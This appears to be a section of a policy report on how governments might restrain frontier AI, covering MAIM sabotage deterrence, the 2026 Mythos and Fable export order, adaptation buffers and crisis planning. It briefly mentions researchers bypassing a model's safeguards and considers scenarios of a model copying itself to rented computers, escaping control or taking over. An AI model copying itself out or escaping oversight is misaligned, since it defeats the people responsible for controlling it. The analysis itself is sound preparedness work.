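A government is in a stronger position than a company because it can bind all developers in its territory. If Congress made every American company wait 90 days before using a new model for research, Anthropic would not fall behind OpenAI by waiting. This would remove most of the collective-action argument against restraint, leaving only the concern about foreign competition.

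Amodei worries about authoritarian states, but how much restraint that worry rules out depends on the American lead over China, which he puts at six to 12 months. If American companies halved their speed and Chinese ones kept theirs, a nine-month lead would last 18 months. It might last longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. A 90-day wait would not use up the lead, though a permanent halt eventually would.

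A country can slow its rival as well as itself. Amodei would combine slower development with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centers. Zvi agrees, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is. He also doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would not, China is not his decisive objection to a pause, and his case against one rests on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

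The argument for racing China to build advanced AI is strongest when the concern is authoritarian misuse, since a dictatorship with a decisive lead might dominate other countries. Loss of control is the risk for which the argument is weakest, because a misaligned superintelligence would be just as dangerous to Americans if an American company built it. A government that worries about both risks has to ask how much safety it gives up for each month of lead. If its own companies are likely to lose control of what they build, rushing to beat China makes little sense.

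Acting alone may also make an agreement easier to reach. If American companies already obeyed limits that inspectors could check, the United States could offer China a working system instead of a promise. China might simply accept the advantage, but American negotiators could reduce that risk by making some limits temporary and extending them only if China adopted similar ones. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's warning that any deal with an authoritarian government must address secret violations.

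### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that cannot persuade its rival to hold back might threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and bomb the data centers as a last resort.

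The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. Unlike that doctrine, MAIM requires a state to act before it has suffered any harm. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already close to MAIM, since data centers are large, fragile and hard to defend. To make it more stable, they want states to explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centers away from cities and allow some inspection. Alongside deterrence, they propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening each country's economy and army.

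The proposal is attractive because it does not require governments to trust each other. A government that could stop its rival's bid for dominance would have less reason to race, and both governments would have a reason to negotiate limits that make sabotage unnecessary. *AI 2040* uses the same logic when it puts data centers within reach of the rival power.

Deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is doing, and AI research is hard to see. METR needed internal data to establish that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. A foreign intelligence service would face a harder task, especially if a breakthrough came from better methods rather than a huge new data center. Once a state had trained a dangerous model, it could hide copies in several places, so bombing the original data center would achieve little.

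It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. Training a bigger model, automating research and putting AI into weapons could all be ordinary competition or the start of such a bid. If a rival's analysts examined ten harmless projects and had a 5% chance of mistaking each for a real bid, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Attacking a nuclear power's data centers in response to a false alarm could start the kind of war deterrence is meant to prevent.

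MAIM would also do little about a company that loses control of its models without seeking to dominate anyone. The threat of sabotage might give developers more time, but they would still have to use it to make their systems safe. Inspections and hotlines make sense whether or not governments adopt the doctrine, because they reduce the risk that either side misreads the other. Governments should be more cautious about relying on the threat of sabotage until they can agree on what would trigger sabotage and can tell when that has happened.

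## When to act: in advance, at a trigger or after a crisis

A government that has decided how far to restrain its AI companies still has to decide when. It could build up staff, information and legal powers now and regulate later. It could agree on warning signs and prepare a response to each. Or it could draft strong laws and wait for a crisis to make them politically possible. In 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, for which the US government had no settled rules. The events that followed are some of the best evidence on all three approaches.

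### The Mythos and Fable releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it did not release it to the public. It gave access to launch partners and more than 40 other organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models.

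The White House soon asked Anthropic not to let more organizations use Mythos. Officials worried that the model might reach the wrong people and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both the government and new customers, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. They had no legal power to require this, so Anthropic could have refused. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

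On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against hacking. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any "foreign person" access to either model. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. It reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's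 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The two sides explain the order differently. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says all eight other models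 it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check the claim.

On 26 June the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

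### What improvisation achieved and what it cost

The early access in April did the most good. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, that Anthropic would not release the details, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding them. Independent tests only partly support him. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as two of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began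 testing. Mythos was therefore a real advance, but OpenAI soon made a similar one.

SecureBio calls the early access an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. A less careful developer could have released the same model to everyone in April without breaking any law.

The June order produced less. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, computing power for security research, and quick warning of serious misuse. Anthropic might have offered much of this anyway, since it and the government had been testing models together for nearly two years.

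The order had much greater drawbacks. Users lost access to Fable for almost three weeks, and the partners who were repairing software lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two. The new filter interrupts more harmless programming work. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers home and make investors doubt American AI companies. Export lawyers also questioned whether the order was legal. The Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 export law, and people abroad who use a model over the internet do not normally count as importing it.

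OpenAI was affected too. It said in June that only companies the administration had approved would get its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

Still, the order showed that the US government can take a closed model offline in one evening. That speed would have been valuable if the Amazon researchers had found a way to unlock everything Mythos could do.

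### Building capacity before regulating

Christoph Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, predicted something like the June order. In their essay, published on 20 April, they warned that an unprepared government would eventually regulate AI harshly or incompetently. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now and to build the ability to write good ones quickly. They make four assumptions:

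1. AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did could arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to limit its risks and gain its benefits.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

Most of their proposals are about information and people. Developers would publish some safety information and send the more sensitive part to a federal agency. A rule proposed by the Biden administration and later abandoned would have required such reports from about five companies, each sending an email every few months. The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if their company had broken no rule. Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money, since its British counterpart gets roughly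 ten times as much. A reserve corps of private experts would be available in emergencies.

Winter and Bullock also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models count as frontier models. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

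Winter and Bullock's plan has a "radical" budget, with governments spending almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. They think a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing can still be worth paying for. Such a measure may be worth the money, but CAISI and the companies compete for the same few specialists, and bills on whistleblowers and DNA screening compete for time in Congress. Even a government with unlimited funds would therefore have to choose which capacities to build first.

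Winter and Bullock address the objection that officials with new powers will look for excuses to use them. They argue that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that testing models or protecting whistleblowers gives officials little power to abuse. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, after the administration used existing ones against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. Their caution is reasonable, but the June order showed a drawback, because officials who had no law designed for the purpose stretched an export law instead. A narrow power to suspend a model, with published criteria, a time limit and a quick appeal to a court, would be harder to abuse.

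The Fable case also suggests that capacity is not enough. The government had tested the model before release, but it had no agreed rule about which office decides, on what evidence, or how one office's approval binds another.

Timing is the more serious difficulty. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments start building capacity only when the danger is unmistakable, the "decisive window" for a measured response will probably have closed. A critic can raise the same objection to postponing regulation, as they propose. Suppose an agency starts in April 2026 and needs two years to hire and train its staff. If Congress then immediately passes a law that takes effect after 18 months, as most of the SAFE AI Act would, the rules would become binding in October 2029. Brundage, who regards 2025 as a lost year, would not accept that delay. Passing the law first and having its strictest duties begin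 only under stated conditions would help, and Winter and Bullock's essay allows for this.

### Acting on agreed warning signs

Such conditional rules apply the logic of companies' if-then commitments to governments. Well before a model crossed a threshold, a state would have to decide who would act and with what authority, staff and money.

In June nobody had settled this. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it is drafting a scale that scores each jailbreak on four questions:

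- How much more can the user do than with tools that are already available?
- How many kinds of attack does the technique work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily could someone find out about it?

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique scores low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same, and low on the second, because it worked for only one narrow kind of request. Officials using the scale would probably have asked for a fix and left Fable online. But the companies writing the scale would lose money from a recall, so the government should set the level at which it intervenes.

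Agreed thresholds can also cause delay. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments may argue about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, instead of responding, and finds the same pattern in climate negotiations. The delay is likely to be worse in biology, where SecureBio expects danger to grow gradually. SecureBio recommends running the same tests in the same way on every model, so that officials can at least see a sudden rise. It also proposes some legal protection for developers that submit models early and fix what the testers find.

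### Waiting for the opening after a crisis

Disasters have often led legislatures to pass laws when arguments had failed. Congress had been debating a new drug law since 1933 when a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. Within a year, Congress passed the law and added a requirement that manufacturers show a drug is safe before selling it. Congress could act so quickly because a bill already existed.

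After the White House stepped in over Mythos, Shakeel Hashim of Transformer hoped Congress would act. He wrote that nothing spurs Congress like a crisis, and that officials deciding alone who gets dangerous AI might count as one. The Fable order and the Hugging Face break-in have followed, and members of Congress have introduced several bills but passed none. These crises may have been too small, since no one died in either.

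A larger crisis might produce a bad law unless Congress is better prepared. The break-in produced a hurried AI Kill Switch Act that would probably not have applied to the break-in itself. If a disaster happened this winter, Congress would have only unfinished drafts, and the president has already used export law to fill the gap in legislation. Committees could finish the drafting now at little cost, even without the votes to pass anything. They could also write in expiry dates while lawmakers are calm, because emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency.

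Waiting for a crisis before acting works only if the first crisis is survivable. A government could learn what to fix from a cyberattack that blacks out a city for a week, but after a successful AI takeover nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

How early a government must act depends partly on how quickly a dangerous ability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

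Toner doubts that governments can restrict such an ability forever, because the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly even as the cost of building the best model keeps rising. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. GPT-3's falling cost fits her argument. Training it in 2020 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

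The hacking ability of Mythos is a recent example of a buffer. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. On 16 July a Chinese company released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed the same attack, though only once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

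Another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. In Anthropic's tests, it wrote working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos, a difference that could be due to chance (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). On this measure, the buffer lasted between four and five months, but it was longer for complex attacks. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar test (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

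Four months is enough time to deal with one flaw, which typically takes about two months. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw that Mythos finds takes about two weeks to fix on average, and researchers customarily give users about 45 days to install the fix before publishing the details.

The buffer was long enough for organizations with paid security staff, but too short for much of the free software they rely on. Anthropic estimated that Mythos had found nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, though this early count probably missed some repairs. Fixing all 3,900 before GLM-5.3 appeared would have required roughly 40 to 55 repairs a day from then on, and some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were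 much faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model.

Other defenses take far longer than patching. The new federal rules on DNA screening will take 11 months from publication to full effect. If the buffer for a dangerous biological ability were also four months, officials would have to publish such rules at least seven months before any model had the ability. No one has measured the biological buffer, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. Toner, however, thought that the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI described its Deep Research tool as "on the cusp" of giving such help.

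Governments can lengthen the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare, by delaying wide release or by forecasting an ability before it appears. Toner supports both, and accepts limited restrictions that provide more time. The maker of GLM-5.3 delayed its release by two weeks for extra safety tests, which also gave defenders longer to prepare. Such delays may have to offset a shrinking gap between open and closed models. AISI found that the best open models now trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.

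### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Gaining time helps only if people use it. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change AI itself, such as filters and restricted access, from measures that help society cope with existing AI. They divide the coping measures into three kinds by where they act in the chain of harm.

| Kind of measure | What it reduces | Cyberattack on a power grid | Faked videos in an election |
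|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use of AI | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders | Criminal penalties for interference |
| Defense | Harm done when someone tries | AI that detects and blocks intrusions | Labels that show where a video came from |
| Remedy | Lasting damage after the harm | Spare equipment and rapid repair teams | An open investigation and, in extreme cases, a new vote |

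All three kinds build resilience, and the argument for them is that prevention alone is brittle. A developer may release a model without safeguards, someone may cheaply remove them, or a thief may copy the model. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. A government that has relied entirely on restricting access to a model has no other defense once copies spread. In June the Commerce Department showed that it could shut down a closed model in one evening, but that power is no help against GLM-5.3, because anyone may already have a copy.

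Project Glasswing was a defensive measure that did little for organizations attackers had already broken into. A hospital with offline backups and staff who have practiced working on paper can keep treating patients during an attack, whichever flaw the attacker used. Hospitals can take these old precautions without forecasting what the next model will do.

### Planning for capabilities instead of forecasts

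No government can afford every useful precaution. Most governments rank risks by likelihood and severity and prepare for those at the top. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic first on its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with Covid. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, including much of what people fear from AI.

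Mengesha and colleagues propose to begin with what a government must be able to do, a method that defense and disaster planners already use. It has three steps:

1. Write a varied set of crises for each type of threat. In some the harm is intended and in others it is not, for example, and planners choose the crises for variety rather than likelihood.
2. Rate each government capability against each crisis. Raters ask whether it applies, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.
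3. Choose a rule for picking capabilities, and apply it to the ratings.

A capability deserves priority if it is useful in many possible futures or protects cheaply against the most severe ones. An official who can convene the right agencies within an hour is useful in almost any crisis. A tested way to cut off a model that has copied itself to rented computers might never be needed, but it costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.

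The researchers tried the method on biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and seizures of power. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the results are only illustrative. Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, coordinating institutions was decisive in 4% of the crises, while containing a deployed model was decisive in 32%. A government that prepared only the capabilities that are useful in every kind of crisis would be well organized but might still be unable to stop the worst cases.

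The pilot also suggests why loss of control is hard to prepare for. Responding to some of those crises required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, while responding to biological crises required few that had no substitute. If each capability works 90% of the time and they fail independently, a response that needs three of them succeeds 73% of the time, and one that needs 12 succeeds only 28% of the time. Raising each capability's reliability to 95% lifts the success rate of the 12-capability response to 54%. Partial preparation can therefore help substantially against a virus but does very little against an escaped model.

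The method still depends on judgment because someone has to choose the crises. An earlier American list of 15 contained 12 about terrorism, which skewed the plans that followed. The method also gives likely and unlikely crises equal weight unless planners weight them by likelihood, which requires the forecasts it was meant to avoid. Its main advantage is that officials who disagree completely about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on who should respond to a crisis.

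### What resilience cannot reach

Remedies depend on the harm stopping, people surviving it, and institutions being willing to repair the damage. A cyberattack on a bank usually meets all three conditions. A pandemic meets them less well, because medicine and money can limit the deaths but not reverse them.

An AI takeover meets none of these conditions. Toner excludes it from her argument because people, who have long experience of adapting to new weapons, have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Resilience can help earlier, during a gradual loss of control in which organizations hand more and more decisions to AI. Organizations can still reverse that if they keep staff who know how to do the work.

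Courts, a free press and competing companies can help make a country resilient to an attempted seizure of power, but they cannot help it recover once a dictator controls them. A government also cannot undo the leak of a dangerous secret, such as a stolen AI model or published instructions for a pathogen.

Useful work on these harms has to come before they occur, when the evidence is weakest and political will is lowest. Governments also cannot count on having until a model's public release to prepare, because companies use their models internally first.
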